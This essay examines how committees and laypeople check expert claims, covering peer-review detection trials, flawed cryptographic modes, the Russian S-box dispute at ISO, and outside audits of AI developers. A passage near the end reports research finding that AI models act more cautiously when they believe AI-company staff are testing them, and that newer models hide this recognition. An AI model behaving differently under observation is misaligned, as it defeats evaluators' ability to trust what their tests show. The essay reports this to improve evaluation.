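Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more optimistic than Hardwig. She argues that anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can usually judge whether scientists are trustworthy and whether the trustworthy ones agree. In her method, a layperson ranks people who make scientific claims by expertise, from other laypeople to leaders of the field, and gives much more weight to those who publish research in it. The layperson also looks for signs of dishonesty, such as faked data or misleading quotations, and for refusals to share data or methods.

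Anderson's most useful test for a committee is whether people respond to argument. In her example, someone who rejects evolution says that no fossils show one species turning into another. A fossil expert lists a series of fossils leading to modern whales, and the first speaker repeats his claim. An onlooker can see that he hasn't answered without knowing any biology. Similarly, the buyer might ask why the engineer's report covers only new batteries, and be told again that the short test catches the same faults.

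The test has limits, which Anderson partly acknowledges. If the speaker had replied that two of the whale fossils were reptiles, he would have been wrong but would still have passed, because he had given an answer. So the test catches evasive people more easily than well-prepared liars. It also works only if somebody has asked the question, which is one reason for the buyer to ask hers in writing.

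Anderson's way of finding a consensus is harder to use here. Her main case is climate change, on which the public can find research reviews, surveys of scientists and national academy reports. There may be only a handful of specialists in the hour-long battery test, and no one has surveyed them. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until there is a consensus. On a committee that means abstaining, and since ISO doesn't count abstentions, the members who do vote decide, including those with the most to gain.

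*Second-order assessment of scientific expert claims and sharing epistemic burdens* directly challenges Anderson's view that these judgements are easy, and calls for experts to carry more of the burden. This seems right for standards committees. The engineer could state in plain language which batteries he tested, which results would have counted against the short test, and who else has seen the full data. That would take him perhaps an hour, and the buyer could then ask a second expert much better questions.

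### Trusting procedures instead of people

Other critics doubt that individual judgement is the right place to start. Contessa's *It Takes a Village to Trust Science* (2022) distinguishes individual, semi-social and social approaches to public trust in science and develops a social one. The central idea of Cardiff University's shorter *What's The Social Approach to Public Trust in Science?* (2022) is that it is primarily societies and social groups that trust or distrust science.

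For standards, the idea suggests that the buyer shouldn't have to assess the engineer's character. She could rely on a rule that a laboratory with no stake in the result must run both tests on the same batteries before the vote. This rule protects every member, including those who didn't think to ask questions. It also makes a false claim less likely to win an endorsement, which raises the likelihood ratio.

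Procedures still depend on people, because somebody has to choose the laboratory and report its results. Hardwig, as Kappel summarises him, concludes that self-interest often can't replace trust in keeping researchers honest, because colleagues detect cheating too rarely and deal with each other too few times. A procedure can also miss the main question. Anthropic's promised yearly review, for example, left out whether its safeguards worked.

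For the battery claim, requiring a comparison is clearly better than relying on anyone's opinion of the engineer, because a laboratory can settle it. But if he says he chose one hour only because it was a round number, there may be nothing to rerun, and the committee would have to decide whether to believe him.

### Agreement among AI evaluators

When several outside evaluators support a developer's safety claim, a reader has to ask how independent they are of the developer and of each other. Evaluators with deeper access depend on contracts with the developer, and some reviewers have personal ties, like Stelling and Murray's link to G42's framework. Such ties don't show that an evaluator's conclusions are wrong. But two evaluators who both accept the developer's description of its model are partly repeating the developer, so their reports don't count as two independent endorsements. The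 evidence is weaker still if the developer can influence what evaluators publish. Suppose five independent evaluators, as reliable as the ordinary checkers above, examine a claim, and the developer may publish one favourable report and hold back the rest. Even if the claim is false, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one evaluator endorses it. A reader who sees that report and assumes there was only one evaluator will think the claim is 75 per cent likely to be true, when the probability should be about 55 per cent.

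## Getting a claim checked when reviewers are unpaid and short of time

Five endorsements add little if four of them repeat the first, and a committee may also fail to check a claim at all. Every member receives the draft and would like someone to test the submitter's numbers, but each has a reason to leave that work to the others.

### When everyone could check

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this problem in 1985 as a game called the volunteer's dilemma. According to *Let George Do It*, the players decide at the same time whether to take on a task. If at least one of them does, the whole group benefits, but only the volunteers bear the burden.

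Suppose a standards committee has N members. Checking a claim places a burden c on the member who does it, mostly in working time. If at least one member checks it, every member gains b, because a bad standard would hurt them all. Let b be five times c, so that c/b = 0.2.

A member would check the claim herself if she knew that nobody else would, since she would gain b and lose only c, but she would leave it to others if she knew that one of them would check. Nobody knows what the others will do, though. The only stable outcome in which all members behave alike is for each to check with the same probability, at which checking and not checking are equally good for her.

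Let q be the probability that a given member doesn't check. If she checks, she ends up with b − c. If she doesn't, she gets b unless all N − 1 of the others also fail to check, which has probability q^(N−1). The two are equal when:

b − c = b × (1 − q^(N−1)), and therefore q^(N−1) = c/b

Nobody checks if all N members leave it to the others, which has probability q^N:

P(nobody checks) = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

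| Members | Chance that a given member checks | Average number of checkers | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 1.7 | 13% |
| 20 | 8% | 1.6 | 18% |

The average number of checkers hardly changes as the committee grows, but in a large committee several people sometimes do the same work and sometimes nobody does it. As membership grows, the chance that nobody checks approaches c/b, or 20 per cent here. So in a big committee the time a check takes matters much more than the number of members. If the check took half as long, the chance that nobody in the twenty-member committee did it would fall from 18 to 9 per cent. This is another reason to make submitters attach a list of the clauses a change affects.

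In experiments, people volunteer less often as the group grows, but more often than the formula predicts, and large groups don't reliably fail more often than small ones. The formula leaves out motives such as pride in one's work and the wish to look competent in front of colleagues.

The volunteer's dilemma also treats all members as identical. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2018), in *Heterogeneous Groups Overcome the Diffusion of Responsibility Problem in the Volunteer’s Dilemma*, argue that groups of unequal members can avoid leaving the work to one another. If one member has a laboratory and can run the test in an afternoon, she is the obvious person to do it. On a standards committee, however, the member with the best laboratory may well work for the submitter.

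The simplest remedy is for the chair to ask a particular member to check a particular claim by a particular date. If she agrees, nobody has to guess what the others will do, and the committee only has to add a line to the minutes. ISO's rules already make project leaders responsible for drafts and deadlines, and it would be a small step to have them record who tested each important claim and how. Voters would at least know from an empty entry that nobody had tested the claim.

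### How much one reader finds

The volunteer's dilemma assumes one check is enough. Researchers have planted errors in papers and sent the papers to a medical journal's reviewers to see how many of the errors they would find.

In one such trial, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. Some reviewers saw the authors' names, some had to sign their reports, and one group didn't know it was in a study. Only 221 reviewers, or 53 per cent, sent back a report, and on average they commented on two of the eight weaknesses. The groups showed no statistically significant differences in the number of weaknesses found, so having to sign a review doesn't seem to have made people more careful.

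*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger experiment at the same journal, the *BMJ*. The researchers randomly assigned 607 reviewers to a training workshop, a self-taught training package or no training. Over the course of the study, they sent every reviewer the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, before any training, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

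Reviewers varied a great deal in how many major errors they found. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the first paper, with some reviewers finding four or five major errors and others none. Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how the researchers had assigned patients to treatments. More than 60 per cent of those who recommended rejecting a paper mentioned it, compared with less than 40 per cent of the other reviewers. Reviewers were particularly poor at spotting errors in the context of the study.

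According to a summary by ASAPbio, a non-profit that works on scientific publishing, both groups of trained reviewers found significantly more major errors than the untrained group at first, but the benefit had disappeared six months later. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, which pooled four trials with 616 reviewers, found no effect of training on the quality of reports, although the trials' results differed widely. In the one trial that measured time, a review took about 117 minutes with training and 109 without.

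These results don't transfer directly to committees. The reviewers had about two hours to judge a whole paper, and someone checking a single claim should do better. But the researchers planted errors that a reader could find on the page, whereas a submitter who leaves out a failed test gives reviewers less to notice.

The *BMJ* figure also gives a rough idea of what a panel would catch. If each reviewer finds 2.58 of nine errors, or about 29 per cent, the chance that a reviewer misses any given error is about 71 per cent. Three reviewers working independently would all miss it 36 per cent of the time (0.71 × 0.71 × 0.71), so together they would catch about 64 per cent of the errors. Catching 90 per cent would take seven reviewers.

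Real panels probably do worse, because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose each reviewer has a 66 per cent chance of spotting each of three easy errors and a 10 per cent chance of spotting each of the other six. The average reviewer still finds 2.58 errors. But three reviewers now catch only about half of the nine, mostly the easy ones, and ten reviewers catch 77 per cent instead of 97. Panels do worse still if members read each other's comments before forming a view, or trained under the same people.

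Poor detection also makes the volunteer's dilemma worse. If a check finds a given flaw only 29 per cent of the time, its expected benefit to the person who does it falls from b to 0.29b in the formula. In the committee of twenty, the chance that nobody finds the flaw then rises from 18 to 68 per cent.

### Flaws that reached published standards

Cryptography offers some unusually clear cases, because whether a cipher is broken doesn't depend on its designers' opinion. A block cipher scrambles data in small blocks, and a mode of operation is a method for applying it to a whole message. Some modes attach a tag that lets the recipient detect tampering. Designers usually publish a mathematical proof that their mode is secure as long as the underlying cipher is, and committees rely on these proofs.

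OCB2 was a fast mode of this kind. Its designer published it with a proof in 2004, and an ISO/IEC standard included it in 2009. In late 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu showed that an attacker could forge messages that the recipient would accept as genuine. Two weeks later Bertram Poettering showed that the mode also failed to keep messages secret, and three days after that Tetsu Iwata showed how to recover a whole message. In January 2019 ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 (2019), the subcommittee responsible for the standard, announced that everyone should stop using OCB2. The second edition of the standard, ISO/IEC (2020), dropped it.

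The flaw lay in a condition of the proof. OCB2 uses one of its components in two slightly different ways, and the component is secure only if it never processes the same input both ways. The designer knew and stated this rule, but he and everyone after him overlooked that OCB2 can break it when the recipient processes the last block of a forged message. The basic attack requires one encrypted message and a few trivial calculations, and it always works. The repair adds one operation of the simplest kind per message.

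Finding the flaw didn't take difficult mathematics, and OCB2 was well known. Cryptographers repeatedly studied it and its sister modes, but mostly asked other questions, such as what happens if a user makes a mistake. At least one later analysis supported OCB2's security and has since needed rethinking. Inoue and Minematsu were rereading the proof for educational purposes and to look for possible improvements, not to find an attack. When they found a small gap, they first tried to close it because they strongly believed the design was secure.

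This looks like the volunteer's dilemma combined with poor detection. Rereading a proof that everyone accepts is slow and usually goes unrewarded, since a paper confirming an old proof would be hard to publish. The committee could have made the check easier by asking the submitter for a table listing every place where the mode uses the component and why the rule holds there. The submitter would then have had to fill in the entry for the last block.

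GCM, a rival mode, is more widely used, and its case was less serious. David McGrew and John Viega designed it in 2004, and NIST recommended it in 2007. *Breaking and Repairing GCM Security Proofs* (Iwata, Ohashi and Minematsu, 2012) showed that an intermediate step in the designers' proofs was false. Such proofs set an upper limit on an attacker's chance of success, and that limit grows with the amount of data. Without the false step, the published limits were unproven. The paper repaired the proofs, but the new limits were looser by a factor of roughly 2^22, or about four million. *GCM Security Bounds Reconsidered* (Niwa, Ohashi and colleagues, 2015) later reduced that factor to 32.

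GCM therefore held up well. But for five years, users of a recommended standard relied on a number that nobody had established. By then, as Iwata and colleagues noted, several of the main protocols that protect internet traffic used GCM.

EAX Prime was checked before NIST had decided whether to approve it. It is a variant of an earlier mode, EAX, changed to save computation and memory in small devices such as smart electricity meters. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, included it in a standard for these meters and proposed it to NIST in 2011, and NIST asked for public comments. *Attacks and Security Proofs of EAX-Prime* (Minematsu, Lucks and colleagues, 2012) then described efficient attacks on very short messages. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *EAX’, Knight Rider, and an admission of defeat* (2012) that NIST's approval had been almost certain until that day.

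EAX has a security proof, but that proof does not automatically cover even a slightly modified version. Minematsu and colleagues pointed out that nobody had published any security result for EAX Prime. A committee member with no training in cryptography could have discovered this by asking which published proof covered that exact version, and the lack of one was a good reason to wait. The check that did happen came in time only for NIST. A second standards body and a Canadian specification had also adopted the mode, and Minematsu and colleagues noted that some smart meters and their management systems already used it.

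Iwata and Minematsu both worked on the GCM flaw, the EAX Prime attacks and the case against OCB2. Many people use and discuss these modes, but very few seem to reread the proofs closely enough to find such errors. If those two had worked in another field, some of these flaws might still be in the standards.

A Japanese standard from 1978 shows that the problem also arises with easier subjects. It listed the characters that computers should be able to handle, but after its release people noticed that several had no known meaning or pronunciation. These became known as ghost characters. *A Spectre is Haunting Unicode* (McCann, 2018) explains how one of them, 妛, came about. The cataloguers wanted to record a character from a place name, with the sign for "mountain" (山) above the sign for "woman" (女). They couldn't print it as one character, so they printed the two signs separately, cut them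 out, pasted them onto a sheet and copied it. On the copy, the edge between the two pieces of paper looked like a pen stroke, and someone added it to the character.

Investigators later traced most of the ghost characters by interviewing the cataloguers. The work was slow. McCann describes how they had to search without page numbers, and one of the references now runs to seven volumes of about 900 pages each. The results appear in appendices to the 1997 revision of the standard, 19 years after the error, according to Jim Breen's comment on Language Log's *Spectral Sinographs* (2018). Breen had discussed the matter with members of the Japanese committee. The investigators found no definite source for one character, 彁.

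By then the ghost characters had spread to Unicode, and removing them would cause problems for existing software and documents. An international committee that copies characters from a national standard can cite a respectable source for each one, but the citation proves only that the national committee included it. If the cataloguers had recorded a page number for every character, anyone could have checked an odd one in a few minutes.

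### Paying people to find faults

A committee can also make checking worth a reviewer's time by rewarding whoever finds a flaw. The reward has to be large, because most checks find nothing. If one submission in ten contains a serious flaw and a reviewer who looks has a 29 per cent chance of finding it, she will find one in about every 35 submissions she checks. The reward must therefore be worth more to her than the time she spends on those 35 checks.

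Open competitions in cryptography give unpaid reviewers reasons to check claims. A standards body or a group of researchers invites designs from anyone, publishes them all and gives everyone time to attack them. Entrants have an interest in breaking their rivals' designs, and outsiders can publish any successful attack under their own names. Attacks are also more likely than usual to succeed because many of the designs are new.

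Careful public review takes a lot of reviewers' time. *NIST's cryptographic standardization process* (2014), comments that the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein sent to NIST and published on his blog, describes the competition to choose SHA-3, a method for computing a short fingerprint of a file. The competition took 200 cryptographers and years of public effort. Bernstein lists eleven other cryptographic publications that NIST issued over the same period. Giving each of them as much attention would have taken 2,200 reviewers, or the same 200 people for decades. He argues that the GCM flaw could have been found without a scientific advance, and that NIST was publishing standards too quickly for anyone to review them properly. He wants NIST to delay a standard until there is clear evidence of adequate public review, and to abandon it if the review doesn't produce a solid consensus.

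Bernstein discloses that he had received three grants from NIST, one of them for cryptographic competitions. His diagnosis is convincing, but his remedy would delay standards. Makers of smart meters wanted an encryption method in 2011, and they would probably have invented their own, with even less review, if the official bodies had offered nothing for six years.

Competitions can miss flaws too. In 2013 cryptographers announced one for modes that both encrypt and authenticate, partly because researchers had recently found so many problems with existing modes. Its final portfolio, complete by 2019, included OCB3, the successor to OCB2. *A weakness in OCB3 used with short nonces* (2024) reported a small flaw in OCB3's proof. A nonce is a value the sender uses for only one message. If the nonces are short, the mode can lose both secrecy and protection against tampering until the user changes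 the key. The cause was again a condition that the proof relied on, this time without stating it.

A full competition therefore makes sense for the few designs that almost everything else depends on. For the rest, the EAX Prime case suggests that a less demanding method can work, in which the committee publishes the exact text, says plainly that approval depends on the outcome, and gives specialists enough time to attack the design. The committee could improve the odds by writing to the handful of people who have found such flaws before and offering to pay them for a week's work.

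### How far AI evaluators' time goes

The volunteer's dilemma applies to every claim in an AI model's system card that no outside evaluator is under contract to test. Thousands of people may read the card, and each can assume that somebody better placed has checked the claim. The dilemma doesn't apply to the tests an evaluator is contracted to run, because the evaluator has been assigned that task.

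The main problem for evaluators is that there are too few of them, and demand is growing. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), reports that no standard yet exists for a rigorous audit and that qualified people are hard to find. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because it can't audit the work of a role it lacks. By that rule, two or three excellent testers can't audit a large developer however long they stay, and the minimum size of an audit team grows with the company.

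Even a decent team has little time to check each claim. In a hypothetical case, five testers working ten eight-hour days have 400 hours. If the system card makes 60 claims that matter, they have less than seven hours for each, and they still have to write the report.

The evaluators could test all 60 claims once, or have two people independently test the 30 most important. At the *BMJ* reviewers' rate of 29 per cent, the first plan would catch 29 per cent of all flaws. The second would catch 49 per cent of the flaws in half of the claims, or about 25 per cent overall if flaws are spread evenly. But if more than about 58 per cent of the possible harm comes from those 30 claims, testing them twice prevents more of it. This is quite likely in AI, since a false claim about help with biological weapons matters far more than one about translation quality. The evaluators need to choose the 30 claims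 themselves, since a developer could steer them away from its weak points.

Chiodo also says that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. An engineer who can explain in ten minutes which test log matters makes a claim easier to check, as a page number would have done for the ghost characters.

### What automated checking changes

Software can reduce the effort of checking much further. If a program cut the effort of a check to a tenth, c/b would fall from 0.2 to 0.02, and the chance that nobody in a committee of twenty checked would drop from 18 per cent to under 2. For work that mainly requires patience, such as tracing a redefined term through a standard or comparing every number in a summary with its source, this removes most of the problem. Software can also check a proof if the author writes out every step in a form a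 computer can process. Such software accepts the use of a result only if the author has shown that its conditions hold, so it would probably have exposed the gap in OCB2's proof. Writing a proof this way takes a lot of work, but the submitter does it, not the reviewers.

The number of times a committee runs a checking program matters much less than the kinds of error the program can recognise. In the earlier example with three easy errors and six hard ones, a program that recognises only the easy kind will find three of the nine however often the committee runs it. A hundred reports from one program are close to one report repeated a hundred times. Using two programs built in different ways helps more, and so does having a person look only at what the program can't assess. An evaluator who uses a developer's own AI model to check that developer's claims should be especially careful, since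 the checker may share the blind spots of the model it is checking.

AI models are also difficult to test because they can react to the tester. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, reported that leading models behave differently depending on who they believe they are talking to. The researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only the identity they presented. The effects were small on average, but when the models believed they were talking to employees of an AI company, they tended to answer more cautiously and reason longer and more critically. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do.

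An automated test can send a model a million prompts and measure its behaviour very precisely. But if the model treats every prompt as coming from a tester, the test measures only how it behaves under test, and sending more prompts won't correct that. Chiodo told Krywko that evaluators must find ways to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that examining a random sample of ordinary use doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems before they happen. Both points seem right, because staged tests can look for dangers that haven't occurred yet, and samples of ordinary use can show whether the model behaves as it did in the tests. To do both, evaluators need the developer's permission and more staff time.

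## Checking claims about how something was designed

When submitters say how they designed something, a committee often has nothing to rerun, as with the battery engineer's choice of one hour. It usually has to accept their account unchecked or reject the product. Two Russian algorithms, the hash function Streebog (a fingerprinting method like SHA-3) and the block cipher Kuznyechik, are exceptions because outsiders found a way to test the designers' account against the algorithms themselves.

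### A table with 256 entries

Both algorithms use the same S-box (substitution box), a table that replaces each of the 256 possible byte values with another. It turns 0 into 252, 1 into 238 and 255 into 182, and each output occurs exactly once.

Kuznyechik splits a message into blocks of 16 bytes. It runs each byte through the table, mixes the bytes together, adds part of the key and repeats this several times. The mixing and adding are linear, so without the table an attacker could write the cipher as simple equations and solve them for the key.

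Léo Perrin, a cryptographer at the French computer science institute Inria, explains in *On the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik* (2020) why designers should say where such a table came from. A pattern in the table may interact badly with another part of the algorithm, and analysts can look for this only if they know the pattern. A pattern can also make the table faster to compute in hardware, but only for people who know about it. Worse, the designers may have built in a backdoor, a weakness that only they know how to use.

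Designers normally explain their tables. In *Streebog and Kuznyechik*, a talk to internet engineers, Perrin (2019) named only two prominent exceptions, the Russian table and one in Skipjack, an American government cipher.

### What the designers said and what outsiders found

Russia made Streebog a national standard in 2012 and Kuznyechik in 2015, without an open competition for either. The specifications listed the 256 entries of the substitution table that both use, but didn't explain them. When cryptographers asked about the table at conferences, the usual answer was that the designers had picked it at random from some set.

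The designers gave a fuller account in September 2018, after several countries had raised the question in an ISO ballot. In *A Memo on Kuznyechik S-Box*, Shishkin and Marshalko (2018) wrote that the table dated from 2007 and came from a pseudo-random search, in which a computer generates candidates and keeps a good one. They listed five properties that the search took into account, such as resisting two standard kinds of attack and leaving no value unchanged. They added: "No secret structure was enforced during construction of the S-box."

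By then outsiders had already found structure. They were looking for a decomposition, a short recipe that produces the same table. A function can have several decompositions. For example, you can compute 4x² by squaring x and multiplying by 4, or by doubling x and squaring the result. Biryukov, Perrin and Udovenko published the first decomposition in *Reverse-Engineering the S-Box of Streebog, Kuznyechik and STRIBOBr1*, which was circulating by 2015. Perrin and Udovenko published a second in 2017. Perrin found both bulky and odd, and suspected that a simpler one lay underneath.

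He published it in January 2019 and called it TKlog, after TC26, the Russian committee that designed the algorithms. It works as follows:

1. The recipe uses a special arithmetic with only 256 elements, in which every byte except 0 is a power of one fixed byte. It takes the exponent, or logarithm, which is a number from 0 to 254.
2. It divides the exponent by 17, which gives a quotient from 0 to 14 and a remainder from 0 to 16.
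3. It turns the remainder into one value and the quotient into another, and combines the two. A remainder of 0 and an input of 0 have simpler rules of their own.

The arithmetic, together with an ordering of 15 numbers and five constants, determines the whole table. Perrin published a short program that computes the table this way, so anyone can check that it reproduces all 256 entries.

The recipe sorts 240 of the table's inputs into 16 groups of 15, and the outputs follow the same pattern in every group, shifted by a fixed amount. According to Perrin, Arnaud Bannier had earlier shown that one type of backdoor needs a table that maps groups to groups in a similar way. The Russian table has the required kind of group among its outputs but not among its inputs, so the result doesn't apply. Perrin had no attack, and he said so in his 2019 warning to internet engineers, *Structure in the S-box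 of the Russian algorithms (RFC 6986, RFC 7801)*.

### How unlikely the pattern is

People often see patterns in random data, so the finding needed a measure of how unlikely it was to arise by chance. *Anomalies and Vector Space Search* (Bonnetain, Perrin and Tian, 2019) introduced one called the anomaly. A property with an anomaly of a should appear in about one in 2^a random tables, so an anomaly of 10 means about one table in a thousand, and an anomaly of 20 about one in a million.

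For TKlog the calculation is short. There are 256! ways to arrange 256 outputs, which is about 2^1684. Only about 2^82.6 of them are TKlog tables. The chance that a random table is one of them is therefore:

2^82.6 / 2^1684 ≈ 2^−1601

The anomaly is about 1,601. Perrin compares this to winning the French lottery 66 times in a row.

This figure is small enough to allow for a reasonable objection. Perrin defined the TKlog family after studying the table, and a person who looks long enough at any table may find some family that contains it. The Russian delegation argued similarly that almost any S-box has some kind of structure. But even if there were a million other families as small as TKlog, the chance that a random table belonged to at least one of them would be no more than about 2^−1581.

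A second calculation avoids the objection because it doesn't depend on any particular family. A program without input produces at most one table, so the number of tables with short programs can't exceed the number of short programs. Somebody wrote a 78-byte (624-bit) program that produces the Russian table on an ordinary processor. Fewer than 2^625 programs are that length or shorter, so fewer than 2^625 of the 2^1684 tables can have one.

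| Property | Chance that a random table has it | Anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to the TKlog family | About 2^−1601 | About 1,601 |
| Has a program of 165 characters or fewer | At most 2^−528 | At least 528 |
| Has a program of 78 bytes or fewer | At most 2^−1059 | At least 1,059 |

The result depends a little on the programming language, since somebody could invent one in which the Russian table is a single command, but nobody designed ordinary processors around this table.

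The designers' claim would be hardly more plausible if they said they had searched for a good table instead of taking the first one they drew. If they drew 2^90 tables at random, about a billion billion billion, the chance that even one was a TKlog would be at most 2^−1511. Filtering out bad tables wouldn't change this, because a filter can only select from the tables drawn. Bonnetain and colleagues also found that nearly all tables picked uniformly at random have the same cryptographic properties and lack of structure. They concluded that several of the designers' claims were factually wrong.

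The designers may have used "random" in a narrower sense, meaning that they fixed the TKlog recipe and drew its constants at random. Perrin doesn't think this would excuse them. Suppose a friend promises to choose five numbers at random between 0 and 1,000,000, comes back with 5, 2, 4, 5 and 3, and explains that he rolled dice. His numbers are random and in the promised range, but he didn't mention that they could only be from 1 to 6.

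The odds rule out an unstructured random search, but they don't show why the structure is there or who knew about it. The designers may have wanted a table that was easy to build into hardware. The people who answered the questions may have sincerely repeated what a colleague told them, and Perrin notes that nobody outside knows for certain who made the table. A deliberate backdoor would also fit, but the only evidence for one is the structure and the poor explanation. In *Experts Doubt Russian Claims That Cryptographic Flaw Was a Coincidence*, Tomer Ashur, who represented Belgium in the ISO discussion, told Cox that he didn't believe it was a backdoor but that it was still a concern.

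### How the ISO working group handled it

The cryptography group in ISO/IEC's security subcommittee had several chances to ask about the table earlier. The first working draft, which it discussed at Hamilton, New Zealand, in 2017, contained an empty sub-clause that Japan's experts suggested deleting. The editor explained that the sub-clause was meant to describe the S-box and that the text had disappeared when he converted the file to PDF. At a later meeting in Wuhan, the sub-clause contained the table. The Japanese experts asked how the designers had generated it and were told that the designers had chosen it at random.

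This history comes from *Meeting Report for the Discussion on Kuznyechik and Streebog* (Yoshida and Hammell, 2019), the group's own record of its April 2019 meeting in Tel Aviv. Dunkelman, an Israeli cryptographer who took part, writes in *Adventures in Cryptographic Standardization* that the group hadn't even asked for a full design rationale for Streebog. In October 2018, about three months before Perrin published TKlog, ISO published a standard that included Streebog. Kuznyechik was still a draft amendment to a different standard.

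In Tel Aviv, the Danish expert asked Russia for an explanation because the submission hadn't mentioned the structure, and Austria's expert wanted to know why it hadn't. The British said that the group's credibility depended on getting an explanation before it adopted the algorithms, and they wanted to consider removing Streebog if the explanation wasn't good enough. The United States, France, Germany, Israel, Luxembourg and Spain took similar positions. France also suggested telling the public that the matter was under study, and pointed out that the group had no "quarantine" procedure for marking a published algorithm as doubtful without deleting it.

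Vasily Shishkin replied for Russia and the design team. He had five main arguments:

- Perrin's work contained no attack, and a structure should worry people only if it leads to one.
- The designers hadn't known about the structure and had never hidden how they made the table.
- When they made it, designers didn't usually publish the starting values of such a search.
- Russia uses the algorithms to protect classified information, so it would be "dumb" to plant a weakness in them.
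- ISO's standards still contained SHA-1, a hash function that researchers had actually broken.

The first argument is true but weaker than it sounds. Shishkin and Marshalko wrote in 2018 that many years of analysis had found no weakness in the table, but analysts did not know the table's simplest structure until January 2019. Their failure to find an attack before then is therefore weaker evidence that the table is secure.

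Tanja Lange, another cryptographer at the meeting, disputed the third and fourth arguments. The competition that chose AES, the most widely used block cipher, had set an example of openness before the Russians designed their table. The US government had also recommended Dual EC, a random number generator that probably contained an NSA backdoor, for its own use.

The argument about SHA-1 is the strongest. Grigory Marshalko added that other algorithms in ISO's standards had no clear origin either, and asked when the rules had changed. A Russian expert warned that removing an algorithm because of a "concern" would set a dangerous precedent. Their point about consistency is fair, but it is a reason to review the other algorithms as well. The group briefly considered studying the origins of every algorithm in its standards, but didn't start a study.

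Experts then tried to find out how the search had worked. Shishkin said that the team had chosen the table one byte at a time, checked afterwards that no output occurred twice, and stopped looking for a better table when they were "exhausted". Taken literally, this can't have happened. If a computer draws 256 bytes independently, the chance that all of them differ is 256!/256^256, or about 2^−364, so the search would never have found a usable table. Shishkin may have meant a method that avoids repeats, or his answer may have been shortened in the minutes. Either way, nobody could have repeated the search from his description. Stephan Krenn of Austria said that the five properties in the memo needed more precise limits before anyone could replicate the search. Orr Dunkelman asked how much computing the team had used, and Shishkin said he could estimate it later.

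The group finally agreed on a six-month study period and delayed the cipher. Shishkin and Krenn were to run the study together. It asked four questions:

1. Does anyone know of an attack on either algorithm that is better than the generic attacks that work on any design of its kind?
2. How likely is the TKlog structure, given a stated method of generating the table?
3. How likely is any other structure?
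4. Does anyone know a method for finding a structure in a random table?

Bernstein, whose comments to NIST called for more public review, had insisted on including the probability of the structure. But none of the questions was a plain request for the designers' own program. The reviewers had to look for attacks and calculate odds, while the designers, who knew the answer, could wait.

### What happened to the two algorithms

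Ashur expected that nobody would find a vulnerability within six months and that the group would move on. Instead, Dunkelman reports, the group cancelled the project at its Paris meeting in October 2019. By then the Russian delegation was saying that it had lost the code that generated the table. In Paris, Perrin met the alleged designer, who also said that the table was random and the program lost.

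The delegation could have tried to revive the project at the April 2020 meeting, which was planned for St Petersburg but moved online. Dunkelman's account ends there, with Kuznyechik outside ISO's standards and Streebog still in the 2018 hash function standard. The group therefore treated the same table differently in the two algorithms, mostly because of timing. It could stop a draft by not agreeing to it, but removing a published algorithm required a decision to act, and nobody had an attack to justify removal.

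Dunkelman also lists anti-Russian bias among the delegation's arguments. Comparisons with China and the United States count against this claim. China had submitted a cipher called SM4 as part of the same project, and its delegation had supplied all the design documents without being asked. The group was willing to go ahead with SM4, although the delay to Kuznyechik held it up.

### Simon and Speck

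American experts proposed two ciphers designed by the NSA, Simon and Speck, to the same ISO group. Ashur and another cryptographer, Atul Luykx, were among those who opposed the ciphers. In *How we avoided a second Dual EC DRBG fiasco* (2018), they announced that ISO would not standardise them for encryption and complained that the NSA had repeatedly refused to explain its design decisions and choice of parameters. After strong opposition, the agency released a paper in 2017 that it presented as the design rationale. Ashur and Luykx thought that the paper left many questions open and that outside analysis didn't support the claim that the ciphers were secure.

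This account comes from two campaigners, who called the NSA's behaviour strange and aggressive. The agency did eventually publish a rationale, which is more than the Russian team did. A code-breaking agency may also have a genuine reason for secrecy, because listing every attack it had guarded against could reveal methods that other countries don't know.

But a committee can accept that reason and still reject the cipher. Ashur and Luykx argued that it didn't matter whether a backdoor existed, because including ciphers that people doubted so much would damage ISO's reputation. Rejecting ciphers on those grounds is hard on an honest submitter who can't speak freely. It does little harm to users here, since Dunkelman counts seven other block ciphers in the relevant ISO standard, but it would harm them more if there were no alternative.

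### A procedure that others can rerun

Perrin and his colleagues needed three attempts over about four years to recover a recipe a few lines long. Whoever made the table could have written it down in an afternoon. As with the list of affected clauses, it makes sense to have the submitter supply the recipe, provided the committee asks early enough.

The designers of AES showed how to do this in an explanation that Perrin's talk reproduces. It starts with five design criteria. They took a published formula that met the first three, but noted that its simplicity might help a particular kind of attacker, so they added another step. They explained how they chose that step's constants, and said that anyone who suspected a trapdoor could substitute a different table, because even an average one would probably be secure.

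Random choice can be just as open if the submitter publishes the program that draws the tables, the exact threshold for every property, the rule for when to stop, and the seed (the starting value that determines everything the program draws). Anyone can then run the program and get the same table. The 2018 memo included none of these. Its criteria were mostly "as small as possible", which doesn't define when to stop.

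Publishing the seed isn't quite enough, because a dishonest submitter can try many seeds. Suppose he knows of a secret weakness that occurs in one random table in a million. After trying a few million seeds, he will almost certainly have found a table with the weakness, and he can publish its seed as if it were the first he tried. To prevent this, the submitter could publish the program first and let the committee take the seed from an event nobody controls, such as a lottery draw on a date the committee announces in advance.

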